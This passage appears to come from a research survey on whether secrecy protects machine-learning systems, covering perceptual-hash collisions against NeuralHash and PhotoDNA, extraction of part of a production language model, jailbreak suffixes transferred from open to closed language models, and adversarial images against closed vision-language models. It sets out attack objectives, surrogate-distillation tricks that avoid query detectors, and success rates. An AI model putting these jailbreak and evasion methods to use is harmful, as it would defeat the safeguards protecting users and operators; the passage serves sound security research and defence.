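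More systematic attacks followed. According to Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel's *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, Struppek and colleagues (2022) changed images imperceptibly until NeuralHash gave each one the same code as a different picture.

Apple's system had safeguards that did not depend on keeping NeuralHash secret. In its security review, Apple (2021) described having the code on every phone as an advantage, because outside researchers could check that it did what Apple claimed. The phone held the list of banned hashes only in encrypted form, and Apple's servers could not decrypt any match until an account had about 30 of them. After that, a second, independent perceptual hash would check low-resolution copies of the matching images, and human reviewers would look at any that matched again.

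The threshold of 30 matches protected users against accidental matches. Apple had compared 100 million ordinary photographs with the database and found three false matches, but assumed a much higher rate of one in a million. If false matches were independent, an account would need about 5.8 million photographs before the chance of 30 accidental matches reached one in a trillion. The threshold protects much less against an attacker, because someone who can make one colliding image can make 30. The system depended on the second hash and the reviewers to catch deliberate collisions.

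### Would a second, secret hash have worked?

After the collisions appeared, Apple told reporters on a call that the second hash would catch such images before any reviewer saw them. This hash ran on Apple's servers, and Apple did not publish its details. Tsai (2021) quotes press coverage of the call, along with Schneier's doubt that the second hash was part of the original design. Apple's security review describes the second hash, but it is dated only "August 2021", so the date doesn't show whether the review came before the collisions.

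An attacker could not extract this hash from a phone, and could hardly query it, because they would learn nothing from a failed attempt. They would have to make images that collided under NeuralHash and hope that the collisions transferred to it.

The evidence on transfer mostly supports Apple. *Adversarial collision attacks on image hashing functions* (Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer, 2020) tested nine hashes, three simple formulas and six based on neural networks. With full knowledge of the hash, the researchers could produce an exact collision for at least 94 percent of the image pairs they tried. Very few of these collisions carried over to an unrelated hash, and the researchers considered secrecy a suitable defence. Similarly, Liu and colleagues found that, for photographs, a wrong label chosen by the attacker rarely transferred from a single surrogate.

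The word "unrelated" matters, however. A hash is a chain of steps, $h = f^n \circ \dots \circ f^1$, such as shrinking the image, extracting features and turning these into bits. If two images $x$ and $y$ give the same result after some early step $i$,

$$f^i \circ \dots \circ f^1(x) = f^i \circ \dots \circ f^1(y),$$

then every later step gives the same result as well, whatever it does. Suppose that two hashes begin with the same steps. An attacker who knows only one of them can aim for a collision at the end of the shared part, and the images will then collide under both. Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer found that attacking an intermediate step could produce collisions that transferred across hashes of different sizes or architectures. All three of their simple hashes convert the image to shades of grey and shrink it with the same method. A second hash that reused part of NeuralHash's network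 would therefore have given much less protection than one designed separately, even if Apple had kept both secret.

In *Mitigating the Collision of Apple's CSAM NeuralHash*, Dwyer (2021) used CLIP, a public OpenAI model that relates images to text, as a stand-in for the second check. CLIP told the colliding images apart, but nobody had made those images to fool it, so the test shows only that an attacker who ignores the second check would fail.

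Even a low transfer rate can add up over 30 images. If each image had an independent 1 percent chance of also matching under the second hash, at least one would match about 26 percent of the time. A reviewer would then see an obviously innocent picture, so the victim would be safe unless the reviewer made a mistake. An attacker who also wanted to deceive the reviewer would need images that looked illegal to a person.

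The second hash could not stop evasion, because it examined only images that NeuralHash had already matched. An illegal image altered to escape NeuralHash would never reach it. Placing a secret check behind a public one makes false accusations harder, but not evasion.

Nobody found out how well the arrangement would have worked, because Apple withdrew the plan after strong criticism of its effects on privacy and security. NeuralHash itself is still on Apple's devices.

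### Collisions found without knowing the design

Microsoft's PhotoDNA is a better test of long-term secrecy. It dates from 2009, more than 150 organisations use it, and Microsoft has never published the algorithm. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024) gives the lack of public source code as one reason researchers had studied such perceptual hashes so little.

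*Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) reports that attacks on PhotoDNA followed soon after its code leaked. Secrecy therefore seems to have held back published research for years, though we can't tell from this what anyone did in private.

The leaked code lets people run PhotoDNA without showing them how it works. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, in a paper to appear at USENIX Security 2026, showed that this is enough to find errors. They computed hashes for 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces and looked for different pictures with matching hashes. They did not alter the photographs or use any knowledge of either design.

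An ideal 96-bit hash would produce its first collision after about $2^{48}$ (280 trillion) images. In Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel's tests, NeuralHash produced its first after about 70,000 images, and 12 in the whole collection. PhotoDNA counts two images as a match if their codes are close enough, and Microsoft keeps the required distance secret. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found one false match at the stricter of two distances that earlier researchers had recommended, and 32 at the looser one. Apple reproduced all of their NeuralHash results and told them it was looking into solutions. A newer version of NeuralHash, which seems to have reached Macs in early 2024, had very similar error rates.

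These results also slightly weaken the case for a second hash. Both functions produced false matches on faces, but neither did on a collection of pictures without people. If two separately designed hashes tend to fail on the same kind of picture, the second will catch fewer of the first's mistakes than it would if their errors were independent.

### Part of a language model, for $20

PhotoDNA and NeuralHash leaked because people had the code. Keeping a model on a server prevents this, but the model's answers can still reveal some of its weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the last layer of two of OpenAI's language models through the public interface.

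The attack relies on a fact about how these models end. A language model summarises the text so far in an internal vector $v$ with $d$ entries. It then multiplies $v$ by a matrix $W$ to get a score for every token, or piece of a word, that might come next:

$$z = Wv.$$

The model may output tens of thousands of scores, but $v$ has only $d$ entries, perhaps one or two thousand, where $d$ is the model's internal width. However many lists of scores an attacker collects, at most $d$ of them can be linearly independent, and the rest are combinations of those. The attacker can therefore find $d$ by counting the independent lists. The attacker can also recover $W$ from the same lists, but only up to an unknown change of internal coordinates, because $Wv = (WG)(G^{-1}v)$ for any invertible matrix $G$.

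The researchers recovered the last layer of ada and babbage for under $20 and found that the models' widths were 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the width of the larger gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost less than $2,000. They told the companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive.

This was a much smaller loss than Cylance's. The attacker gets one layer out of many, which isn't enough to compute how a change to the input affects the answer, as a white-box attack requires. The companies could also limit the damage by changing what the interface returned, whereas Cylance could not take back the copies on its customers' machines.

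### Whether real attackers need the model

Researchers carried out all of these extractions. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that real attackers mostly use simple tactics. In the few recorded attacks on machine-learning systems, the attackers guessed, either blindly or by a rough rule of thumb. The phishing pages with cropped and blurred images that NIST describes come from one of their case studies. They also quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who thinks that the optimisation behind an adversarial example takes little effort, and that most of the effort goes into building a tool that produces many different attacks with no obvious feature in common.

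This could mean that secrecy gives very little protection, since attackers who guess don't need the weights, or that secrecy works and attackers guess because they can't get the weights. Counting the attackers who use gradients doesn't show which explanation is right. The phishing study also covered only pages that the detector had scored as uncertain, so it would have missed any adversarial page that the detector classified as harmless with high confidence.

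Cylance's case suggests the two readings are compatible. Adding text to a file is as simple as any trick Apruzzese and colleagues describe, and CERT warned that unsophisticated attackers could use it. But Skylight had to study the model to learn which text to add. One skilled person with a leaked model can give a method to thousands of people who have never computed a gradient. If such a method spread, a survey of real attacks would record it as a simple tactic, and the leak behind it would be easy to miss.

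Secrecy mattered more for preventing NeuralHash collisions than for preventing evasion. In early tests, some ordinary edits changed an image's hash, so a person trying to avoid detection might not have needed the network. But the published attacks that produced a collision with a chosen image did use the network.

Owners can also hide how a system reacts, as well as its weights. Apruzzese and colleagues describe "invisible" systems, whose users may not know whether the system has reacted to them, when it did so or why. Their example is Facebook's defence against spam, where the sender may receive only delayed feedback that other systems have also influenced. An attacker then can't easily train a substitute model or run a query-based search, because they don't know which attempts succeeded. Proofpoint, by contrast, revealed its system's reactions by attaching scores to the mail.

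Many owners don't try to hide their models. Apruzzese and colleagues cite a 2021 study of mobile apps with on-device machine-learning models, in which 41 percent of the apps did not protect their models at all. They also cite interviews in which practitioners were asked about defences against adversarial attacks and mostly wondered why they should bother. Berlin similarly argued that plenty of more common attacks already get past the detectors, so a company may reasonably deal with those first.

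Apruzzese and colleagues treat the question as one of cost, since an attacker with enough resources can defeat any defence. Proofpoint's customers could hide the scores at almost no cost. Moving NeuralHash to Apple's servers would have kept the network off people's phones, but it would also have prevented outsiders from checking what the network did, which Apple wanted them to be able to do.

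## Adversarial text carried from open to closed language models

Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading language models secret and train these closed models to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply anyway. In 2023 researchers claimed that an attacker could generate jailbreaks automatically on small open models, whose weights anyone can download, and then use them on closed models. Later tests confirmed this for some closed models and found almost no transfer to others.

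### The suffixes of 2023

The claim that adversarial text carries over from open to closed language models comes from Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They left the harmful request unchanged and added a string of tokens, called a suffix, after it. Most earlier jailbreaks were scenarios people had invented by hand, and automatic searches had largely failed. A token can only be swapped for another whole token, not changed in tiny steps like the colours of an image, so an attacker can't simply follow the gradient.

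An automatic search also needs a goal that doesn't require knowing the harmful answer in advance. Zou and colleagues aimed for the opening of the reply, because a model that begins by agreeing usually goes on to comply. Let $x_j$ be a harmful request, $t_j$ an agreeing opening that repeats it, and $p_i$ the probability that surrogate $i$ assigns to a text. The search looks for a single suffix $s$ that makes the agreeing openings likely for many requests and several surrogates at once:

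$$\min_s \; \sum_i \sum_j -\log p_i\big(t_j \mid x_j, s\big).$$

Summing over the surrogates serves the same purpose as in Liu and colleagues' ensemble attack on photographs. The surrogates were two sizes of Vicuna and one of Guanaco, all open models. On Vicuna itself, the method elicited 99 of 100 harmful behaviours.

Success on closed models varied widely. Zou and colleagues report rates of up to 84 percent on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66 percent on Google's PaLM 2 and 2.1 percent on Anthropic's Claude 2. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) restates the results for each model separately, with over 85 percent for GPT-3.5 but a little over 45 percent for GPT-4 and Claude 1. The rate therefore fell by a factor of about 20 from Claude 1 to Claude 2. Anthropic kept the weights of both versions secret, so secrecy can't explain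 the difference. Claude 2 presumably had better safety training or a filter around it.

Vicuna's makers had trained it on answers from ChatGPT, and Zou and colleagues noted that this may be why their suffixes worked so much better on OpenAI's models. If so, Vicuna was more like the substitutes that Papernot and colleagues trained on the answers of MetaMind's classifier than like an unrelated public model. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the suffixes also worked two thirds of the time on PaLM 2 and nearly half the time on Claude 1, neither of which had any known link to Vicuna.

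### Weak transfer in later tests

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested how well such strings, which they call triggers, transfer among 13 open models. They found transfer inconsistent, and the journal version, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025), calls it "poor and inconsistent". Since all 13 models were open, a company's hidden filters can't have caused the failures.

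A model's vulnerability to triggers also depended on its safety training. Models that were only fine-tuned to imitate good answers were more vulnerable than those trained with preference optimisation, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. Most triggers made on the models that were only fine-tuned also worked on new harmful requests from five other domains. A trigger can therefore be universal across many requests but still fail on other models.

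Several differences could explain why Zou and colleagues found so much more transfer. They optimised each suffix on several surrogates, whereas Meade and colleagues tested whether a trigger made on one model works on others. The targets' safety training probably matters too, but it can't explain why the suffixes worked on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, because OpenAI had also trained those models on human preferences. A more plausible reason is that Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT conversations.

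*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (Lin, 2025) concludes that jailbreak prompts often overfit the surrogate model they were optimised on. Demontis and colleagues had described a similar problem in classifiers.

Better optimisation has improved attacks on the surrogate far more than it has improved transfer. In *TAO-Attack*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) optimised suffixes on a single Vicuna model and tried them on four closed models. They used GCG, the 2023 method of Zou and colleagues, and two refinements of it.

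| Method | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 30% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| I-GCG | 30% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| TAO-Attack | 82% | 8% | 6% | 4% |

I-GCG and TAO-Attack both succeeded every time on three open models, where they could use the weights. On the three newer closed models in the table, neither succeeded more than 8 percent of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo is again the exception, which fits the objection about Vicuna. But it is also the oldest of the four closed models, and other kinds of jailbreak work easily on it too, so its link to Vicuna may not be the reason.

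GCG's 30 percent success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo is far below the 85 percent reported for 2023. The newer test used one surrogate model instead of three, OpenAI may have changed GPT-3.5 Turbo in the meantime, and the scoring may have been stricter. According to *SoK*, a comparison of jailbreak methods by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), Zou and colleagues used an automatic judge with fixed rules, such as whether the reply begins with an apology. In the newer test, GPT-4 Turbo and then a person had to confirm that the answer was harmful.

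The newest target in the table, Gemini 2 Flash, dates from 2025, so these results don't show how the leading models of 2026 would respond.

### Predicting which jailbreaks transfer

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, looked for measurable conditions under which a jailbreak transfers. They used 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, ranging from 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts. They then collected ten replies to each prompt from every model, about two million replies in total.

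A language model can refuse a prompt once and comply with it the next time. For nearly one prompt in five, the ten replies ranged from completely harmless to completely harmful. Angell and colleagues therefore defined two measures. An automatic judge gives each reply $r_k$ a score from 0 to 1 for how helpful it is to someone making the harmful request. The strength of a jailbreak $\tilde p$ is its average score, and its success is its best score:

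$$\mu(\tilde p) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10} \text{score}(r_k), \qquad \delta(\tilde p) = \max_k\, \text{score}(r_k).$$

Angell and colleagues measured a prompt's strength on the surrogate and its success on the target, where they required a score of at least 0.5. A prompt that gets one fully harmful reply and nine refusals has a strength of 0.1 and a success of 1. The success measure suits an attacker who can try ten times, but it overstates the chances of one who can try only once.

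To measure how similar two models are, they gave both the same 10,000 harmless instructions and recorded each model's internal numbers for every instruction, four fifths of the way through its layers. For each instruction, they listed the 100 others that the model represents most similarly. If $G$ and $G'$ are the resulting sets of neighbour pairs for the two models, the similarity is

$$m = \frac{|G \cap G'|}{|G \cup G'|}.$$

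Suppose the two models agree on 60 of the 100 neighbours for every instruction. Their lists then contain 140 different neighbours in total, and the similarity is 60/140, or 0.43. Two unrelated lists would share only about one neighbour by chance. Rotating a model's internal coordinates doesn't change the score. This is an advantage because two networks can compute the same function in rotated coordinates, as Gupta and colleagues showed. The measure also leaves out harmful requests, so it doesn't simply detect whether two models refuse the same things.

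Angell and colleagues then measured how well a jailbreak's strength on one model, the surrogate, predicts its success on another, the target. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen jailbreak that succeeds on the target was stronger on the surrogate than a randomly chosen one that fails. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect prediction.

Strength was a better predictor when the two models were more similar. No pair of highly similar models had a low AUROC, although some dissimilar pairs had a high one. A model that differs from all public models may therefore still be vulnerable, because some jailbreaks may exploit weaknesses that nearly all language models have.

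The relationship was much stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters, and Angell and colleagues suggest that it strengthens with scale. But only six of the 20 models are that large, which gives 15 pairs. Three of the six are versions of Llama with 70 billion parameters, and the stronger relationship may partly reflect that they belong to the same family.

AUROC measures how well a jailbreak's strength on the surrogate predicts whether it will fool the target, not how often jailbreaks transfer. If only one jailbreak in 100 fooled the target, but that one was always among the strongest on the surrogate, the AUROC would still be close to 1. A high score means an attacker can use the surrogate to pick the most promising jailbreaks, which helps most when the attacker has few attempts.

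### Harmless answers as training data

Similar models often come from the same developer or learn from the same data, so similarity might accompany transfer without causing it. Angell and colleagues tested this by making a surrogate more similar to its target through distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's answers.

The surrogate trained on the target's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's tendency to refuse, which would have made the surrogate useless for testing jailbreaks, so they mixed in 5,120 examples of the surrogate's own refusals. They never sent the target a harmful request during this training. They did this for three pairs of models, each from different families:

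| Target | Surrogate |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Qwen 2.5, 7 billion |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | Llama 3.2, 3 billion |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | Qwen 2.5, 14 billion |

Similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42 for the Gemma pair, or from about 44 shared neighbours in 100 to about 59. The gain is substantial, because few of the 20 original models had a similarity above 0.5 with any other. For the other pairs, similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.12. Distillation barely changed similarity when the surrogate and target came from the same family.

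Distillation increased transfer for all three pairs. In one test, Angell and colleagues selected prompts that were strong on the surrogate from the fixed set of 10,329. Those selected using the distilled surrogate did better on the target than those selected using the original. Since the set of prompts was the same, the distilled surrogate must have better predicted which ones would work. In another test, they optimised new suffixes on each version of the surrogate, and those from the distilled version transferred better, however strict the cut-off for strength.

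This is good evidence that similarity contributes to transfer, but Angell and colleagues tried only one training setting on three pairs, and all the targets were open models. They compared surrogates before and after training on the target's answers, but didn't compare them with surrogates trained on equally good answers from another model. Part of the improvement might therefore come from extra training in general.

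Distillation would be hard for the target's owner to notice. Detectors such as Blacklight look for near-copies of earlier queries, and 52,000 different harmless questions contain few of these. A filter for harmful requests would also find nothing. Variety probably also makes the answers more useful to the attacker, whereas the near-identical queries of Suya and colleagues made some surrogates worse. The owner could still notice the number of questions, but far fewer than 52,000 might be enough, because similarity rose sharply early in training and then levelled off.

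### Optimised strings and ordinary language

Many jailbreaks are readable text based on tactics that people devised, such as persuasion or role-play. Xu, Hu and colleagues compared 13 attack methods, including several of this kind. In most of them a language model writes at least some of the text, so the results are only indirect evidence about text written entirely by people.

To measure transfer, they built prompts against four models (DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3) and tried them on three others (Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.2). The transfer ratio is

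$$\gamma = \frac{\eta}{\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ is the success rate on the model the prompts were built against and $\eta$ is the success rate on the new one. The table also gives the number of tokens each attack used per request, measured on Llama 3.

| Attack | Approach | Average transfer rate | Average transfer ratio | Tokens per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Adaptive | template with an optimised string | 43.4% | 0.46 | 444,005 |
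| PAP | persuasion | 35.8% | 0.90 | 13,790 |
| ReNeLLM | request disguised as a harmless task | 32.3% | 0.43 | 5,682 |
| ActorBreaker | conversation over several turns | 30.6% | 0.62 | 81,789 |
| PAIR | repeated rewriting by a language model | 28.4% | 1.34 | 74,162 |
| CipherChat | request in code | 3.7% | 0.14 | 3,890 |

LLM-Adaptive's 43 percent is the highest average transfer rate of the 13 methods. It isn't a reliable estimate of the rate on a closed model, because all three targets were open and two belong to the same families as models used to build the prompts. PAP transferred almost as often and used about a thirtieth of the tokens.

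PAP also kept most of its success on a new model, while LLM-Adaptive lost more than half. But readable text doesn't guarantee a high ratio, since ReNeLLM lost as much as the optimised attack. A ratio above 1, like PAIR's, can arise when the original model is better defended than the new one. An attack can also have a high ratio even if it usually fails on both models. For example, one that works 2.5 percent of the time on the first model and 11 percent on the second has a ratio of 4.4.

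Xu, Hu and colleagues also tested closed models, but attacked them directly, so most methods could adjust their prompts to the target's replies. Their success rates therefore do not measure transfer.

| Attack | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Qwen2.5-Max | o1-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Adaptive | 95% | 0% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| PAP | 62.5% | 61.5% | 10% | 15% | 33.5% |
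| ReNeLLM | 83% | 0% | 68.5% | 79.5% | 27% |
| ActorBreaker | 70% | 73% | 53% | 35.5% | 25% |

The optimised attack almost always failed on the newer closed models, while the conversational attack worked on at least a quarter of requests on every model. Some of the differences depended on the choice of requests. On a second set of requests, LLM-Adaptive's success rate on Qwen2.5-Max rose from 0 to 74 percent, and ReNeLLM's on Claude fell from 79.5 to 36 percent. The optimised attack still mostly failed on o1-mini and Claude, succeeding on 0 and 8 percent of requests.

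### How hidden weights and public answers affect attackers

Hidden weights hinder an attacker who relies on optimised strings. The attacker has to use a surrogate, and strings that work every time on open models rarely work on closed ones. But the newer closed models may also have better defences, so the whole gap can't be attributed to secrecy. LLM-Adaptive succeeded 95 percent of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose weights are secret, and 99 percent on DeepSeek-V3, whose weights are public. Meade and colleagues' results are better evidence that secrecy protects a model, because transfer was also poor among open models.

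Hiding a model's weights gives little protection against persuasion and disguise. These attacks don't use gradients, and PAP doesn't need feedback from the target. An attacker who does want feedback can prompt the model and see whether it refuses. The owner can make this harder by detecting failed attempts and closing accounts, but that works equally well for a model with public weights that runs on the owner's servers.

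Keeping a model secret may protect it less against optimised strings as more of its answers become public. Some customers of a closed model publish the answers they receive, and others can train on them. Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared, and it may be a good surrogate for ChatGPT even though its makers only wanted a good chatbot. An attacker who downloads such a model doesn't have to query the target to train a surrogate, so the target's owner has no queries to count or block at that stage. The owner can restrict bulk access later, but can't withdraw answers that people have already copied.

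Angell and colleagues conclude that better safety training can't solve this problem, because a surrogate can learn the target's weaknesses from harmless answers. They recommend classifiers outside the model, which an owner can update independently. An attacker would then have to fool both the model and the classifier, much as an attack on Apple's photo scanning would have needed a collision under two hashes.

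Cai and colleagues use transfer to build such a check. A jailbreak made for a large model often draws unsafe replies from small models too. Before a prompt reaches the large model, several small open models therefore draft replies to it, and an existing safety classifier reads the prompt together with the drafts. In tests with two kinds of automatically generated jailbreak, this classifier missed 32.4 percent fewer jailbreaks on average than one that read only the prompt. The benefit varied widely between cases, with a standard deviation of 32.9 percent. The system still handled 98 percent of harmless prompts correctly.

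An attacker who knows about this check would want a jailbreak that works on the large model but doesn't transfer to the small draft models. Such a jailbreak is harder to find if the large model's weights are secret, because a string optimised on small public models is likely to work on the draft models too.

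## Adversarial images carried to closed vision-language models

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. Whether adversarial images transfer to closed models more easily than optimised strings depends on what the attacker wants, even though an attacker can change pixels in tiny steps and can't do this with tokens. Images that make a model misdescribe them now fool recent closed models more than half the time, but images that make a model comply with harmful requests hardly transfer at all, even between open models that share most of their parts.

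A typical open vision-language model has three parts. A vision encoder divides the picture into small squares, called patches, and turns each into a list of numbers, its features. A small network called the connector converts these features into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then takes the converted features and the user's text and generates an answer. Developers often use an existing encoder and language model. One popular encoder is CLIP, the public OpenAI model that Dwyer used as a stand-in for Apple's second hash.

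### Image jailbreaks that work on one model only

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested image jailbreaks on more than 40 open models, 18 of which they built themselves. They started from a list of harmful requests $q_n$, each paired with a compliant answer $r_n$. They then adjusted a single image $I$ to make those answers as likely as possible on every attacked model $v$:

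$$\min_I \; -\sum_v \sum_n \log p_v\big(r_n \mid q_n, I\big).$$

Like the suffixes of Zou and colleagues, the finished image should work with any harmful request. Claude 3 Opus, a separate language model, scored how harmful and how helpful the replies were.

Attacks on 30 models, one at a time, always produced an image that worked on the target model, in fewer than 500 steps, whether or not its language model had received safety training. None of the images worked on any other model, even one with the same vision encoder or the same language model.

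Ensembles of surrogates, which had made targeted attacks on photographs far more successful, didn't help jailbreak images transfer either. Schaeffer and colleagues optimised one image on each of three groups of eight models. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its group, even on requests not used in the optimisation, but it didn't jailbreak any model outside the group.

Jailbreaking eight models took about as many steps as jailbreaking one. This is odd, because attacking an ensemble should be harder, since it rules out changes that exploit one model's peculiarities. An image contains so many pixel values that the search may have found a separate weakness in each model and exploited all eight with one image. There would be no reason to expect such an image to work on a ninth model.

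Schaeffer and colleagues say they failed to find transferable image jailbreaks despite serious efforts, but they don't claim that such jailbreaks are impossible. Other researchers have reported some transfer to open models, in set-ups that Schaeffer's group considers importantly different from its own.

### How similar the models have to be

Schaeffer and colleagues found transfer only between models that were almost copies of each other. Four of these models started from the same CLIP encoder, language model and randomly initialised connector. The first was trained on one dataset, and the other three on that dataset plus one or two more. An image optimised on the first model partly worked on the others.

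They also made an adversarial image against a model after one pass through its training data, then tried the image on the same model after 1.25, 1.5, 2 and 3 passes. The longer the model had trained, the less the image worked.

| Model that received the image | Harmfulness score without the attack | Score with the attack |
|---|---|---|
| the attacked model | – | about 87.5% |
| same start, extra training data | about 15% | 40–60% |
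| same model after three passes instead of one | about 30% | about 40% |

By the third pass, the image raised the score by only about 10 points, roughly a sixth of its original effect.

A third comparison changed the order of training. One model's connector and language model were trained together from the start, while the other's connector was trained alone first, and then both parts were trained together. The image didn't transfer between them, although earlier work had found that the two recipes produce equally good models.

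Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues took the nine closely related models from these tests, set one aside as the target and attacked one, two or eight of the others as surrogates. Transfer improved as they added surrogates. With eight, the image worked almost as well as possible on every target except the model with the two-stage training, where it didn't work at all. They have no mathematical definition of "highly similar", so an attacker can't tell in advance whether their surrogates are close enough to the target. The two-stage model shows that an attacker can be misled by models that seem closely related.

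Training these near-copies changed the connector and the language model but not the encoder. The encoder therefore computed the same features from the jailbreak image in both models. The second model didn't respond as the first had, so the transfer must have failed after the encoder.

### Making one picture look like another to an encoder

An attacker who only wants the model to misdescribe a picture can leave the language model out of the calculation. They choose an original picture $x$, which people will see, and a decoy $t$, which the model should think it sees. They then change $x$ until several public encoders give it nearly the same features as the decoy:

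$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon}\; \sum_m \Big(1 - \cos\big(f_m(x+\delta),\, f_m(t)\big)\Big),$$

where $f_m$ is encoder $m$'s summary of the whole picture. If $x$ shows a dog and $t$ shows a bus, a person still sees a dog, while the encoders produce features that normally mean a bus. The attacker sends the result to the closed model and hopes that its own encoder makes the same mistake.

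Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, published in October, refined this method in several ways. One summary leaves out much of a picture's detail, so they also match the features of its patches. They sort the patches of each picture into ten groups with similar features and look for the cheapest way of pairing the altered picture's groups with the decoy's. If $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the average features of two groups and $P_{ij}$ is how much of group $i$ goes to group $j$, the basic cost is

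$$\sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\,\big(1-\cos(a_i, b_j)\big).$$

Some groups, such as patches of background, have no good counterpart in the decoy. The method gives these groups less weight, because forcing a match would optimize for an accidental resemblance that might not transfer to other encoders.

They also optimise the picture at five brightness levels at once, from a quarter to four times the original, with random shifts in colour. This makes the attack less dependent on exact pixel values, which a closed model may change before passing them to its encoder. In tests on six commercial models, the average success rate fell from 85.5 to 67.5 percent without the brightness and colour variations, and to 69.2 percent without the patch matching.

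### Success on the closed models of 2026

Jia and colleagues used five public surrogates: three versions of CLIP, a small vision-language model (InternVL3-1B), and DINOv2, an encoder trained on pictures without captions. They allowed a budget of 16/255, twice the common 8/255, and paired 1,000 photographs with 1,000 decoys.

To score an attack, the researchers asked the closed model to describe both the altered picture and the decoy in at most 25 words. GPT-4o then rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a rating of 0.5 or more counted as a success. Under its instructions, ratings from 0.5 to 0.7 meant that the descriptions shared a subject but differed in perspective or left out details.

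In August 2026 they tested their attack on five recent models. The table compares it with MPCAttack, which had the higher average of the two earlier methods they ran on these models.

| Closed model | MPCAttack | Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3% | 81.2% |
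| Average | 45.2% | 66.7% |

These attacks are targeted because the attacker chose the decoy. The success rates are higher than those Liu and colleagues reached with four surrogates against classifiers, although a description can match its target more loosely than a label can.

The success rates depend a good deal on the cut-off of 0.5. Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, used the same kind of scoring for their own attack. On GPT-5.4, it succeeded 44.5 percent of the time at a cut-off of 0.5 and 75.4 percent at 0.3. But a generous judge can't account for the high rates at 0.5, because four older attacks scored the same way reached at most 1 percent on every closed model.

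The budget matters even more. Yuan and colleagues tried their attack on three closed models with four budgets and averaged the results.

| Perturbation budget | Average success |
|---|---|
| 4/255 | 4.0% |
| 8/255 | 28.3% |
| 16/255 | 60.0% |
| 32/255 | 80.0% |

At the usual budget of 8/255, most attacks would have failed. A change of 16 steps can leave visible traces, but these help the model's owner only if someone inspects the pictures. Jia and colleagues measured image quality on only three examples, which averaged 0.769 on a standard measure of structural similarity, where 1 means identical to the original.

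Letting a model reason before it answers doesn't protect it from these attacks. When Yuan and colleagues switched on the reasoning modes of three closed models, the attacks' success rates changed by less than three percentage points. They think the attack corrupts what the model perceives, so the model reasons from false information.

Filtering the image before it reaches the model helps somewhat. Jia and colleagues tried six filters with six slightly older commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

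| Filter | Average success |
|---|---|
| none | 85.5% |
| JPEG compression | 80.3% |
| fewer colour levels (4 bits) | 77.8% |
| total-variation smoothing | 73.7% |
| ComDefend (a trained compression network) | 61.8% |
| median filter over 3 × 3 pixels | 60.5% |
| DISCO (a trained purification network) | 58.7% |

A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, takes very little computation and works nearly as well as the trained networks, but it also blurs fine detail in honest users' images. The attack did not account for any of these filters, and an attacker who expected one could include it in the optimisation, as Jia and colleagues already do with brightness.

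The rates in this test are probably too high overall. The test used only 100 image pairs, and the undefended models failed 85.5 percent of the time on these, compared with 75.0 percent on the full 1,000. Jia and colleagues had also tuned their settings on samples of this size, which may have favoured the attack.

### The number and kind of surrogates

The attack needs more than one surrogate to work well. Yuan and colleagues normally used three versions of CLIP. When they used only one, their success rate fell from 76.8 to 23 percent on Claude Opus 4.6 and from 50.8 to 14 percent on Gemini 3 Flash. Jia and colleagues ran three of the same earlier attacks on GPT-5.4 with their five surrogates, so comparing the two papers shows what further surrogates add.

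| Attack on GPT-5.4 | One CLIP encoder | Three CLIP encoders | Five mixed surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 2.0% | 23.4% | 21.9% |
| FOA-Attack | 3.0% | 27.3% | 29.6% |
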